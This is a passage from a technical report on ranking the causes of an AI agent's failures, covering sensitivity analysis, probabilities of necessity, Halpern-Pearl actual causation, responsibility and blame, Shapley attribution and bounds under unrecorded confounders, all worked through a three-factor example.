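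*Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) takes a more cautious approach. It calculates a lower and an upper estimate of each index from bounds on the surrogate's error, bootstraps both, and reports the interval from the low end of the lower estimate's range to the high end of the upper estimate's range. This caution can make the intervals wide. Le Gratiet and colleagues criticise an earlier method that used an upper bound on the surrogate's error, because the bound was rough and reflected the worst error on a test sample.

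Monteiro and colleagues face a similar problem when they estimate the distribution of failures instead of imitating the system. They can compute error intervals without further runs, but these intervals surround the average of their estimates, which can differ from the true Shapley effect if the estimated distribution is biased.

### Guessed input distributions

An operator can count how often budgets are long or tasks are unsolvable, but someone usually has to guess how often a hidden fault is active. The table gives the Shapley effects in the three-factor example for three base rates of H, with everything else unchanged.

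| Base rate of H | Failure probability | T | L | H | Position of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 | last |
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.33 | second |
| 0.10 | 0.190 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.50 | first |

An analyst who has not observed the fault's base rate will rank the fault as the most important factor if they assume a rate of 10%, and as the least important if they assume 1%. The fault moves from last to second at a base rate of about 3.5%, and from second to first at about 6.9%.

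A two-level analysis shows this dependence by drawing possible input distributions in an outer loop and repeating the whole sensitivity analysis for each one in an inner loop. If every base rate from 1% to 10% were equally likely, the fault would rank first in 35% of the draws, second in 37% and last in 28%, so an honest analyst would report its rank as unknown.

These percentages also depend on a guess about how likely each rate is. If the analyst instead spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a rate between 1% and 2% is as likely as one between 5% and 10%, the fault ranks last in 54% of the draws and first in only 16%. One alternative is a probability box, which sets bounds on a distribution without assigning probabilities to the distributions within them. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (2017) uses such boxes for inputs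 with both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. In the example, with bounds of 1% and 10% on the rate, the analyst could conclude only that the fault's Shapley effect lies between 0.09 and 0.50.

Two loops need many runs. Testing 100 possible distributions with 1,000 runs each takes 100,000 runs. *Second-level global sensitivity analysis of numerical simulators* (Meynaoui, Marrel and Laurent, 2019) avoids this by making one set of runs and reweighting it for each assumed distribution. The method then measures which uncertain distribution most influences the results, so that engineers know which one to study further. It assumes independent, continuous inputs and uses a dependence measure that needs a few hundred runs, while variance-based indices need several tens of thousands. *Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces* (2020) describes another approach, which adds the uncertain parameters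 to the list of factors and analyses them all together.

Density perturbation is a simpler method that changes one assumed distribution and measures how far the failure probability moves. In *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012) choose the distribution closest to the original that has, for example, a given higher mean. They need no new runs because they weight each existing failed run by the probability of its value under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. When the base rate of H rises from 5% to 10%, failures with an active fault get a weight of 2 and the others 0.947, and the estimated failure probability rises from 0.145 to 0.19.

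Comparing factors this way requires deciding which changes count as equal. Doubling the frequency of unsolvable tasks raises the failure probability by 66%, and doubling the frequency of the fault raises it by 31%. Adding five percentage points to each frequency instead raises it by 16% for unsolvable tasks and 31% for the fault, which reverses the ranking. Lemaître and colleagues raise this problem and show that using equal relative changes does not solve it in general.

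Sampling error also limits the comparison. In a flood model with about 86 failures in 100,000 runs, the river's flow rate and the friction of its bed had effects clearly distinguishable from those of the other two factors, except for small changes. The intervals for the height of the riverbed upstream and downstream overlapped, so the researchers could not say with certainty how much influence either had. In a simpler model, they could not distinguish a factor with a small effect from one with no effect until they shifted the mean by more than 0.6 standard deviations.

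*Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* (2013) needs only one set of runs for its study of carbon dioxide storage, but reweighting requires runs that cover the new distribution. If no test run had an active fault, reweighting cannot show what the fault would do. If nobody recorded which runs had an active fault, the analyst does not know how to weight each run.

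### Learning the unknown rates from failures

Bayesian updating can use observed failures to replace some of the guesswork. It starts with a prior probability for each possible value of an unknown parameter, multiplies each prior by the probability of the observed data under that value, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the three-factor example, a run with a solvable task or a short budget can fail only because of the fault. If the base rates of 1%, 5% and 10% are equally likely at first, and the log shows 3 failures in 100 such runs, the updated probabilities are 29.5%, 67.6% and 2.9%. So the fault probably ranks second, may rank last, and is unlikely to rank first.

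That conclusion partly reflects the decision to consider only three rates. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely at first, the same data give a 95% interval from about 1.1% to 8.4%, and the fault could still take any of the three places in the ranking. With 50 failures in 1,000 such runs, the interval narrows to about 3.8% to 6.5%, and the fault ranks second across that whole interval. The calculation also attributes every failure without an obvious cause to the fault, so it would wrongly include failures from any other hidden cause.

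Sometimes different parameter values fit the failures equally well. Suppose the analyst knows only that the agent fails in 14.5% of runs, and no longer assumes that an unsolvable task with a long budget always leads to failure. The table shows two explanations that both give exactly that rate.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate from T and L together, without the fault | 100% | 50% |
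| Base rate of H | 5% | 10% |
| First-order index of T | 0.291 | 0.065 |
| First-order index of H | 0.310 | 0.655 |

The two causes matter about equally under explanation A, but the fault matters ten times as much under explanation B. Further runs would make the figure of 14.5% more precise without favouring either explanation, so Bayesian updating would leave their relative probabilities unchanged from the prior. To distinguish between them, the analyst needs a different kind of data, such as the failure rate among runs with an unsolvable task and a long budget. Explanation A predicts that all of these runs will fail, while explanation B predicts that 55% will.

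An analyst can also keep every set of values that fits the data and report the range of results. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to the NASA Langley Uncertainty Quantification Challenge* (2020) does this for a test problem with several unknown parameters. It discards the values that don't fit, ranks the parameters again within the smaller set, and calculates the lowest and highest failure probabilities that the remaining values allow. With more data, fewer values fit, and the ranges of all but one of the unknown parameters clearly shrank.

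The study takes the exception as further confirmation that this parameter is the least important. That is reasonable for the output it measured, since a parameter with little effect on the output leaves little trace in the data. The same inference would be risky for a different kind of failure. A fault in how an agent handles refunds cannot be estimated from logs that contain no refunds, but it could still matter a great deal once a customer asks for one.

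### A wrong model of how the factors combine

The example assumes that the fault is independent of the budget. Suppose instead that 10% of runs carry a fault that becomes active only if the budget is long. The fault is still active in 5% of all runs, and the agent fails in 14.0% of runs instead of 14.5%. Yet the Shapley effect of the budget rises from 0.23 to 0.37 and that of the fault falls from 0.33 to 0.20, so their ranking reverses. The advice changes too, because shortening every budget would now prevent every failure.

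Distinguishing failure rates of 14.0% and 14.5% with reasonable confidence would take about 20,000 runs. But the two models predict very different failure rates for short budgets, 5% if the fault is independent and zero if it needs a long budget. A hundred runs with short budgets would probably be enough to tell the models apart, since an independent fault would have only a 0.6% chance of producing no failures. Bootstrapping the original analysis would not have led to this test, because every resample would have used the same model.

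A ranking is also ambiguous when the inputs depend on one another. Ehre and colleagues explain that one way to handle this is to take the factors in some order and remove from each whatever the earlier ones already account for. A factor's contribution can then depend strongly on its position in the order. Ten factors have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and it is unclear which to trust. An analyst who reports results for only one order should say why that order makes sense, for example because the task is fixed before the operator chooses the budget.

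### Uncertainty estimates inside a system

Many systems also produce their own uncertainty estimates, such as a confidence score for each object that a camera detects. Deglurkar and colleagues tested how such estimates affect two systems and found that the benefit depends on what the rest of the system does with them, so better estimates from one component may not make the whole system more reliable.

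One system warns pilots about vehicles on a runway. A neural network detects objects in camera images and gives each a confidence score, and a tracker determines which objects are real. Researchers compared three trackers that use the scores with a baseline that ignores them. The simplest of the three was the most sensitive to badly calibrated scores, which do not match how often the detector is right. The other two, which use the average and spread of recent scores, were less affected. A good tracker can therefore compensate for unreliable confidence scores.

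The researchers then made the images brighter or darker and measured the share of these changes under which each design's average performance stayed acceptable. For missed objects, the baseline did best at 93%, compared with 22% to 82% for the trackers that used confidence scores. The baseline also did best on false alarms, but it scored zero for locating objects accurately, while the others scored 19% to 32%. The researchers suggest that when altered images cause the detector to miss objects or invent them, even a tracker that uses uncertainty may not recover.

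The other system drives a car. It predicts the path of the nearest vehicle, plans a route and controls the car. The researchers used 12,452 examples from real traffic in Boston and Singapore and altered the last recorded movement of the nearest vehicle. They compared a baseline planner with planners that responded to uncertainty by keeping further away from that vehicle or staying closer to the centre of the lane. Each planner that responded to uncertainty used one of two measures of it, both from the same prediction model.

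At least one combination beat the baseline in both performance and robustness on overall driving quality, and at least one did on safety, but none did on both goals. Staying in the lane improved overall driving but made safety much worse. The results also depended on the uncertainty measure. On unaltered data, the planner that kept its distance had an overall driving cost of −0.0076 with one measure and 0.0290 with the other, compared with 0.0144 for the baseline (lower is better). The second measure did better on safety, with a cost of −0.0263, compared with 0.0038 for the first and 0.0046 for the baseline.

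The results depend on the researchers' thresholds for acceptable performance, and the runway comparison used only 11 brightness levels. The study also treats each decision separately, so earlier decisions don't affect the system's later inputs. In a language-model agent, an early decision to trust a doubtful search result can change every later step, so the effect of better confidence scores could be larger or smaller than in these tests.

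## How can the causes of one particular failure be ranked?

Sensitivity indices describe how outcomes vary over many runs. In a single failed run, each condition had one value and so did the outcome, which leaves no variance to divide. An investigator can still rank the conditions in four ways:

- by how likely each one is to have held (its posterior probability);
- by how likely the failure is to have disappeared without it (its probability of necessity);
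- by how close it came to deciding the outcome (its degree of responsibility);
- by how much of the failure it receives when all conditions share the credit (its Shapley value).

In the three-factor example, the agent fails if the task is unsolvable (T) and the budget is long (L), or if a hidden fault is active (H). When the investigator knows only that the agent failed, each of the four measures ranks these three conditions differently.

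### Which conditions probably held?

The posterior probability of a condition is the fraction of failed runs in which it was present, which is 0.83 for a long budget, 0.72 for an unsolvable task and 0.34 for an active fault. Long budgets rank first only because they are common. Dividing each posterior by the condition's usual frequency reverses the order. Given the failure, an active fault is 6.9 times as likely as usual, an unsolvable task 3.6 times and a long budget 1.7 times.

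An investigator can also look for the most likely combination of conditions. Corso and colleagues define most-likely failure analysis as the search for the most probable sequence of disturbances that breaks the specification. In the example, the most likely combination is an unsolvable task with a long budget and no fault, which accounts for 66% of failures.

A few lines of log can change these probabilities greatly. As in the earlier examples, the probability of the fault rises to 1 if the log shows that the task was solvable, and returns to its usual 0.05 if the log shows that the task was unsolvable and the budget was long.

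But a posterior probability of 1 does not make a condition a cause, as with a long budget on a solvable task.

### Would the failure have happened anyway?

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity of a condition X as

PN(X) = P(F would have been 0 without X | X = 1 and F = 1).

The failed rows of the table with T = 1, where the task was unsolvable, have a total probability of 0.105. A solvable task would have prevented the failure only in those rows where the fault was inactive, which have a total probability of 0.095. The probability of necessity for the unsolvable task is therefore 0.095 / 0.105 = 0.905. The same calculation gives 0.900 for the fault and 0.792 for the budget.

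Each of these figures assumes that the condition was present. Multiplying each figure by the posterior probability of its condition gives the probability that the condition was present and the failure depended on it, which is 0.655 for both T and L and 0.310 for H. In the remaining 3.4% of failures, all three conditions were present and removing any single one would not have prevented the failure.

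If the log shows an unsolvable task and a long budget but has no record of the fault, the task's probability of necessity is 0.95, the same as the earlier calculation gave for the budget. The fault's probability of necessity is 0, because the task and the budget together were enough to make the agent fail.

For a real agent, nobody has the table of rows. Tian and Pearl show that failure rates are enough under two assumptions. One is that nothing confounds the condition and the outcome. The other is monotonicity, which means that the condition never prevents a failure that would otherwise have happened. Then

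PN(X) = (P(F = 1 | X = 1) − P(F = 1 | X = 0)) / P(F = 1 | X = 1).

Long-budget runs fail 24% of the time and short-budget runs 5%, so the formula gives (0.24 − 0.05) / 0.24 = 0.792, which matches the figure from the table. The formula also explains a rule courts have often used, that an exposure must at least double the risk of a disease before they hold someone responsible. If the risk more than doubles and there is no confounding, the probability of necessity is above one half.

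Confounding can make the formula badly wrong. In the earlier case where operators give long budgets to the harder tasks and the budget itself does no harm, the formula would still give 0.792, although the true probability of necessity is 0. If monotonicity holds, Tian and Pearl can correct for this with an experiment:

PN(X) = (P(F = 1) − P(F = 1 | do(X = 0))) / P(X = 1 and F = 1).

If shortening every budget leaves the failure rate at 14.5%, the numerator is 0. If it cuts the rate to 5%, the result is (0.145 − 0.05) / 0.12, which is 0.792 again.

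Monotonicity is doubtful for a time budget, because extra time probably rescues some runs and spoils others. Without monotonicity, the data generally give only a range for the probability of necessity. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) is a recent attempt to narrow that range.

Tian and Pearl also define the probability of sufficiency as the probability that adding the condition to a successful run without it would have made the run fail. It is 1 for the fault, 0.5 for an unsolvable task and 0.2 for a long budget. A long budget is often necessary for a failure but seldom enough to cause one.

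### When removing any one cause changes nothing

In the bottom row of the table, all three conditions hold. The agent would still have failed with a solvable task, with a short budget or without the fault, so none of the conditions passes the but-for test. This is called overdetermination. Halpern and Pearl illustrate it in *Causes and Explanations* with two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest, where either match alone would burn it down. The forest would still have burned if one of them had not dropped a match, so neither arsonist passes the test.

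Halpern and Pearl's solution is to apply the but-for test under altered circumstances. A condition is an actual cause of a failure if it meets three requirements.

1. The condition held and the failure happened.
2. There is some change to the other conditions after which the outcome depends on this one. With the change in place, the system fails if the condition holds and succeeds if it does not.
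3. The proposed cause includes nothing superfluous. Without this requirement, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of the fire.

In the bottom row, if the fault is switched off, the outcome depends on the task and the budget, so both are actual causes. If the task is made solvable, the outcome depends on the fault, so the fault is also an actual cause. A similar legal rule, the NESS test, defines a cause as a necessary element of some set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the two approaches.

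The difficulty is deciding which changes to allow. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a prisoner who dies if either A loads B's gun and B shoots, or C loads and shoots his own gun. In the example, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The earliest version of the definition counted A's loading as a cause of the death because it allowed an imagined case in which B shoots and C does not.

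The three-factor agent has this structure. If the agent failed on a solvable task because of the fault alone, the earliest definition would still count a long budget as a cause. Halpern and Pearl's revised version avoids this by requiring the failure to persist even if one makes only some of the imagined changes. If the fault is switched off and the task is left solvable, the run succeeds, so the budget is not a cause.

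Halpern's stricter modification lets an investigator hold other variables only at the values they actually had. In the bottom row, each condition is then only part of a cause. The causes are two pairs, the task with the fault and the budget with the fault. This answer is more useful to an engineer, because changing both conditions in either pair would have prevented the failure, and no smaller change would have.

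### Responsibility and blame

Overdetermined causes can still differ in how close each came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other conditions that someone would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In an election won 6–5, each of the six winning voters has responsibility 1. In one won 11–0, five others would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. The same figures apply to eleven copies of a model that vote on an answer and are all wrong.

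If the agent had an unsolvable task, a long budget and no fault, the task and the budget each have responsibility 1. In the bottom row, all three conditions have responsibility 1/2. The denominator, k + 1, is the number of conditions, including the one being ranked, that would have to change to prevent the failure. A responsibility of 1/2 therefore means that repairing one condition would not have been enough.

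When some conditions are unknown, Chockler and Halpern average responsibility over the possible situations and call the result the degree of blame. Suppose the log shows T and L but not H. The fault was inactive with probability 0.95, in which case the task has responsibility 1, and active with probability 0.05, in which case the task has responsibility 1/2. The task's blame is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.975. The budget's blame is the same, and the fault's is 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025. These figures add up to 1.975, so reporting them as percentages of the failure would be misleading.

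The ranking depends on whose knowledge the investigator uses, and from when. Chockler and Halpern's main definition of blame uses what a person knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

An operator who grants the agent a long budget, knowing only the usual frequencies, has a blame of 0.195 for a failure. If the operator had first checked the task and found it unsolvable, the blame would be 0.975. Incident reviewers could reasonably disagree about which figure to use, because the choice depends on whether the operator should have checked. Chockler and Halpern describe the same disagreement about a doctor who prescribes a drug without taking the patient's blood pressure.

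They also calculate blame after the event. In their example, a farmer sprays insecticide, which raises the neighbours' chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and one neighbour catches a cold that costs him $300. Before anyone is ill, the spraying costs each neighbour an expected $30. After the cold, the probability that the spraying caused it is 1/3, so the expected cost of the spraying to that neighbour is $100. The probability of necessity is also 1/3, because the example has no overdetermination.

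Experiments give some support to the responsibility measure as a description of human judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews work by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, who had groups play a triangle-counting game and asked participants how responsible each player was for the result. Chockler and Halpern's responsibility measure predicted the answers better than a plain but-for test or a measure of how far each player's count was from the true number. These results are evidence about what people will accept as an explanation, which matters in an incident report, but they do not show that repairing the conditions with high responsibility makes a system more reliable.

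The measure also has limits that its inventors acknowledge. American courts generally don't reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because another also caused the injury, so a degree of 1/2 does not mean half the damages. The only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have responsibility 1, although the second shared the decision with 99 others. Checking whether something is a cause under the original definition is also NP-complete, even when every variable has only two values, so no known method is fast on every large model.

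### Does the verdict depend on the investigator?

A sceptic could object that an investigator can change these verdicts by choosing different variables, without disputing any physical fact. Chockler and Halpern's own example supports the objection. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. In a model that records only who threw, both are causes and each has responsibility 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy has responsibility 1 and Billy has 0. If the investigator then rules out that Billy's accurate throw could miss, Suzy's responsibility returns to 1/2.

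The same can happen with the agent. Suppose all three conditions hold, and an active fault always makes the agent write a false answer within a few steps, before a long budget can do any harm. The original model gives each condition responsibility 1/2. A model that also records how the false answer arose gives the fault 1 and the others 0. When the log shows that T and L hold but not whether H does, the extra variables lower the blame for the task and the budget from 0.975 to 0.95 each, and raise the blame for the fault from 0.025 to 0.05. The ranking stays the same because the two models differ only in a case with a probability of 5%.

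Halpern (2015) describes a more troubling case. Lightning strikes a forest and someone drops a lit match there, and either alone would have burned it down. If the investigator adds a variable for whether the match alone started the fire, the lightning becomes a cause of the fire and the match is not even part of a cause. Halpern defends this on the grounds that an investigator who chooses such a model is interested only in whether the lightning was responsible. That may be acceptable in philosophy, but it would worry a company whose product could be named as the cause of a failure because of how the investigator chose the variables.

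The choice of a normal state can matter just as much. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) argues that equations are not enough to define causes, and adds assumptions about what normally happens. To show why, he describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The drinker survives if there is an antidote or no poison, just as a forest burns if there is one match or another. Yet most people would call a match a cause of the fire but not call the antidote a cause of the survival. Halpern therefore considers only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened.

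Suppose a company's tasks are normally solvable, but one run has an unsolvable task, a long budget and no fault. If long budgets are the standard setting, only the task counts as a cause, because a short budget would be less normal than what happened. If company policy requires short budgets, the budget also counts as a cause, even though the log and the equations are the same.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that causal judgements are partly subjective. For the same car crash, a traffic engineer might blame the road, a sociologist the pub beside it and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up, and all three answers are reasonable. But they argue that although the investigator chooses the variables, the world then determines which equations are correct, and anyone can in principle check them by intervening. Halpern and Pearl call the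 dependence on a model "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it turns a vague argument about causes into an argument about which model is better.

This reply is stronger for software than for forest fires, because an engineer can rerun the agent with a short budget. But rerunning it can't establish whether a long budget was normal. "Normal" can mean frequent, customary, typical or morally required, and these senses can conflict. The reply therefore settles disputes about how the agent works, but not about how someone should have operated it. A careful investigator would calculate the ranking once with each side's variables and normal state, and report any differences between the rankings.

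### Sharing one failure among many events

The responsibility measure works poorly for a 100–99 election because it does not divide a total among the causes, as Shapley values do. The Shapley effects discussed earlier divide the variance over many runs, while the Shapley values of a single run divide the difference between its outcome and that of a reference run. For any group S of conditions, let v(S) be the failure probability when the conditions in S keep their values from the failed run and all the others take replacement values. To find the Shapley value of a condition X, we restore the conditions to their original values one at a time and average, over all possible orders, how much v rises when X is restored. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* justifies averaging on the grounds that conditions that interact receive different amounts of credit in different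 orders.

In the 100–99 election, if the replacement vote is a vote for the losing side, each of the hundred winning voters gets 1/100. For the agent, let the replacement values be a solvable task, a short budget and no fault. In a failed run with an unsolvable task, a long budget and no fault, T and L get 1/2 each. In the bottom row, H gets 2/3, because restoring it produces the failure in four of the six orders, and T and L get 1/6 each. The responsibility measure gave all three equal scores.

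The table compares the measures when the investigator knows only that the agent failed. The last two rows are averages over the possible failed runs.

| Measure | T | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.905 | 0.792 | 0.900 |
| Blame | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The three-way tie in the last row is a coincidence of the frequencies in this example. If the log records an unsolvable task and a long budget, the average Shapley values become 0.483 each for the task and the budget and 0.033 for the fault. The task and the budget then tie under all four measures, far above the fault. In this example, those two extra log entries affect the ranking more than the choice of measure does.

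The same rule can divide a failure among events in time. Corso and colleagues model a test as a sequence of disturbances, one at each step, to which the system reacts. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers explainability as well as how to find failures and estimate their probability. A lecture summarised by Summify explains the attribution method with a cart that balances a pole while random noise disturbs it. If the pole falls, an engineer can remove the noise at one step and see whether it still falls. This leave-one-out test is the but-for test applied to a single step, and it identifies no cause if two bursts of noise were each strong enough to topple the pole. Calculating Shapley values avoids this problem because it tests each burst with every possible combination of the others.

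For a run of 40 steps, there are 2⁴⁰ selections, or about 1.1 trillion. A simulator that needed a thousandth of a second per run would take 35 years to try them all. Summify's summary puts the cost at 40 factorial, which is the number of orders, but many orders share the same selections. The smaller number is still impractical, so the analyst has to sample:

1. Put the 40 disturbances in a random order.
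2. Start with all of them replaced, restore them one at a time in that order, and rerun the system after each.
3. Credit each disturbance with the change in the outcome when it returns.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average the credits.

Each order of the 40 disturbances needs 39 new runs, because the first and last runs are the same every time, so 1,000 orders need about 39,000. If restoring a disturbance never prevents a failure, exactly one disturbance in each order changes the outcome from success to failure. The analyst can find it by repeatedly halving the list, which takes at most six runs instead of 39. With 1,000 orders, the standard error of each Shapley value is at most 0.016. That is precise enough to identify one disturbance with a value of 0.5, but not to rank 40 disturbances with values of about 0.025 each.

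A graded outcome can give more information per run. Corso and colleagues describe safety measures, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles, that show how close a run came to failing. If v is such a measure, a disturbance that brought the system close to failure receives credit even if another one finally triggered it.

### What should replace a removed event?

Every Shapley value depends on the replacement values, which analysts call the baseline. The table gives the Shapley values under four baselines for one failed run that had an unsolvable task, a long budget and no fault.

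| Baseline | T | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task, short budget, no fault | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Solvable task, long budget, no fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsolvable task, short budget, no fault | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Random draws at the usual frequencies | 0.59 | 0.29 | −0.03 |

The second baseline suits an operator who always grants long budgets and wants to know what was different about this run, and the third suits an operator who tests the agent only on unsolvable tasks. A condition that already has its baseline value gets no credit for the failure, so choosing a baseline involves the same judgement as choosing a normal state.

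With random draws, the task gets twice as much credit as the budget because unsolvable tasks are rarer than long budgets. The fault gets a negative value, since a run without a fault is slightly less likely to fail than an average run. The values add up to 0.855 instead of 1 because average runs fail 14.5% of the time.

When conditions depend on one another, the analyst must also choose how to draw the random replacements. Lecture slides by Lee (2022) describe drawing the removed values from their distribution given the values that remain. Suppose the log again contains a label that appears on exactly the unsolvable tasks and has no effect on the agent. With this method, the label gets 0.26, the same as the task, because restoring either one reveals the other. If the analyst instead draws each removed value separately, the label gets 0 and the task keeps its 0.59. Separate draws are therefore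 better for finding causes, but they create combinations that never occur in practice, such as an unsolvable task with no label, and a real agent might behave strangely when given one.

Noise on a cart is easy to replace because it comes from outside and the analyst can set it to zero at any step, and tool outages and random seeds are similar. An agent's own actions are harder to replace. If a search at step 3 returned an outdated price, the analyst could substitute an empty page, a correct price or an error message, and each might lead the agent to do something different. The agent might then never take the action recorded at step 12, and restoring that action would make no sense in the new run. Looking for a single decisive step avoids part of this problem because the agent can choose its later actions again after the correction.

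## What can be concluded when a relevant cause was never recorded?

The rankings for a single failure were based on the full table of the three-factor example, but a real investigator has only the logged conditions. If an unlogged condition affects both a logged condition and the failure, it is a latent confounder, and it can make a harmless logged condition look like the main cause.

### Why more logs may not help

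Suppose the log records only whether each task was unsolvable (T) and whether the agent failed. In this log, the agent fails in 52.5% of runs with an unsolvable task and 5% of runs with a solvable one. The three-factor agent produces these rates because an unsolvable task makes it fail when the budget is long.

A different system could produce the same rates. In that system, unsolvable tasks don't cause failures, but customers sometimes upload corrupted files. A corrupted file always makes the agent fail, and it often removes information that the task needed. Corrupted files appear in 14.5% of runs. In those runs, 72.4% of tasks are unsolvable, compared with 11.1% in runs with intact files.

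| Task | Outcome | Share of runs if unsolvable tasks cause failures | Share of runs if corrupted files cause failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | Failure | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Unsolvable | Success | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Solvable | Failure | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Solvable | Success | 0.760 | 0.760 |

Further runs could not settle which explanation is right, but the best fix depends on the answer. If the operator made every task solvable and left the files alone, the failure probability would fall to 0.05 in the first system and stay at 0.145 in the second. For an individual failure on an unsolvable task, the probability that the agent would have succeeded had the task been solvable (the probability of necessity) is 0.905 in the first system and 0 in the second.

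An investigator can calculate a range instead of a single answer, work out how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, or use a causal graph that allows for unrecorded variables.

### Bounds on the probability of necessity

Suppose an evaluator assigns unsolvable tasks at random, so that nothing else can influence which runs get one. Let p₁ be the failure rate with a condition X and p₀ the failure rate without it. Tian and Pearl show that the probability of necessity of X then lies between

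max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

If runs fail at a rate of 0.525 on unsolvable tasks and 0.05 on solvable ones, the probability that an unsolvable task was necessary for a failure on it is between 0.905 and 1. The lower bound assumes that every run that would fail on a solvable task would also fail on an unsolvable one. Those runs would make up 0.05 / 0.525 = 9.5% of the failures on unsolvable tasks, and the unsolvable task was necessary for the other 90.5%. The upper bound assumes that every run that fails on an unsolvable task would have succeeded on a solvable one.

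In the three-factor example, the true value equals the lower bound because an unsolvable task never prevents a failure. Without that assumption, the data cannot narrow the range further. The upper bound is below 1 only when the two failure rates add up to more than 100%. With rates of 90% and 60%, for example, the bounds would be 0.33 and 0.44.

If customers choose the tasks and the investigator assumes nothing about confounding, the bounds on the probability of necessity are 0 and 1, however long the log is. Assuming that unsolvable tasks never prevent failures does not narrow them.

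An experiment alone is also not enough if the failure happened in ordinary use, because customers may give unsolvable tasks to the agent in circumstances that the experiment did not reproduce. But the log and an experiment together can be informative. Let q be the failure probability when the evaluator removes X from every run. Tian and Pearl's bounds are then

max(0, (P(F = 1) − q) / P(X = 1 and F = 1))

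and

min(1, (1 − q − P(X = 0 and F = 0)) / P(X = 1 and F = 1)).

The table applies them to the two systems with identical logs.

| Data | Assumption | If unsolvable tasks cause failures | If corrupted files cause failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Log only | Unsolvable tasks never prevent a failure | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Log and experiment | None | 0.905 to 1 | 0 to 0.905 |
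| Log and experiment | Unsolvable tasks never prevent a failure | 0.905 | 0 |

The probability of necessity can range from 0 to 0.905 even though the experiment shows that making tasks solvable leaves the failure rate unchanged, because solvable tasks could prevent some failures and cause equally many others. For the probability to reach 0.905, every run that now succeeds on an unsolvable task would have to fail on a solvable one. Few engineers would believe that, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the agent.

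Combining experimental and observational data can also reveal a cause that neither shows alone. In Tian and Pearl's hypothetical lawsuit, a man chose to take a drug and died. In an experiment, 1.6% of patients died with the drug and 1.4% without it. Outside the experiment, half of the patients chose the drug, and 0.2% of them died, compared with 2.8% of those who didn't choose it. The drug looks almost harmless in the experiment and protective outside it, but together the data imply a probability of necessity of exactly 1, meaning that the man would have survived if he hadn't taken the drug.

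The experiment implies that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug. Half of all patients avoided the drug, and 2.8% of that half died, so these deaths account for the full 1.4%. Therefore nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug caused every death among the people who took it.

This conclusion depends on very precise data. If 1.5% instead of 1.4% of patients in the experiment had died without the drug, the lower bound would have fallen from 1 to 0. The calculation divides by the share of patients who took the drug and died, which is only 0.1%, so a small sampling error becomes a large error in the bound. The same would happen with a rare agent failure.

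Recording one more condition can narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter bounds by using other measured variables. Suppose the evaluator assigns tasks at random and also logs the budget. With a long budget, the agent fails on every unsolvable task and 5% of solvable ones, so both bounds equal 0.95. With a short budget, it fails 5% of the time on either kind of task, so the bounds are 0 and 1. Most failures on unsolvable tasks occur with a long budget, so the range for all such failures narrows from 0.905–1 to 0.905–0.952.

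Partial knowledge of the causal structure can help in a similar way. Tian and Pearl classify runs by whether they would fail only with the condition, only without it, either way or neither way. Since the condition was either present or absent in each run, this gives eight groups of unknown size. Each kind of data fixes the combined size of some groups, and a computer finds the lowest and highest probabilities of necessity consistent with those totals. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* uses what the investigator knows about the causal structure to constrain the group sizes further.

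### How strong would a latent confounder have to be?

Another approach is to ask how strong a latent confounder would have to be to explain the whole association between a condition and the failure. Researchers also call this sensitivity analysis, but unlike the variance-based methods described earlier, it varies an assumption about something nobody measured.

Cornfield and colleagues used this argument in the debate over smoking, as *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) recounts. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and smoking itself is harmless, then some other factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a factor, so Cornfield and colleagues concluded that confounding alone could not explain the association.

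Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, make the argument more precise with two numbers:

- a is how many times as common the confounder is in runs with the condition as in runs without it;
- b is how many times as likely failure is with the confounder as without it, when the condition stays the same.

If the confounder has more than two levels, each number is the largest such ratio between levels.

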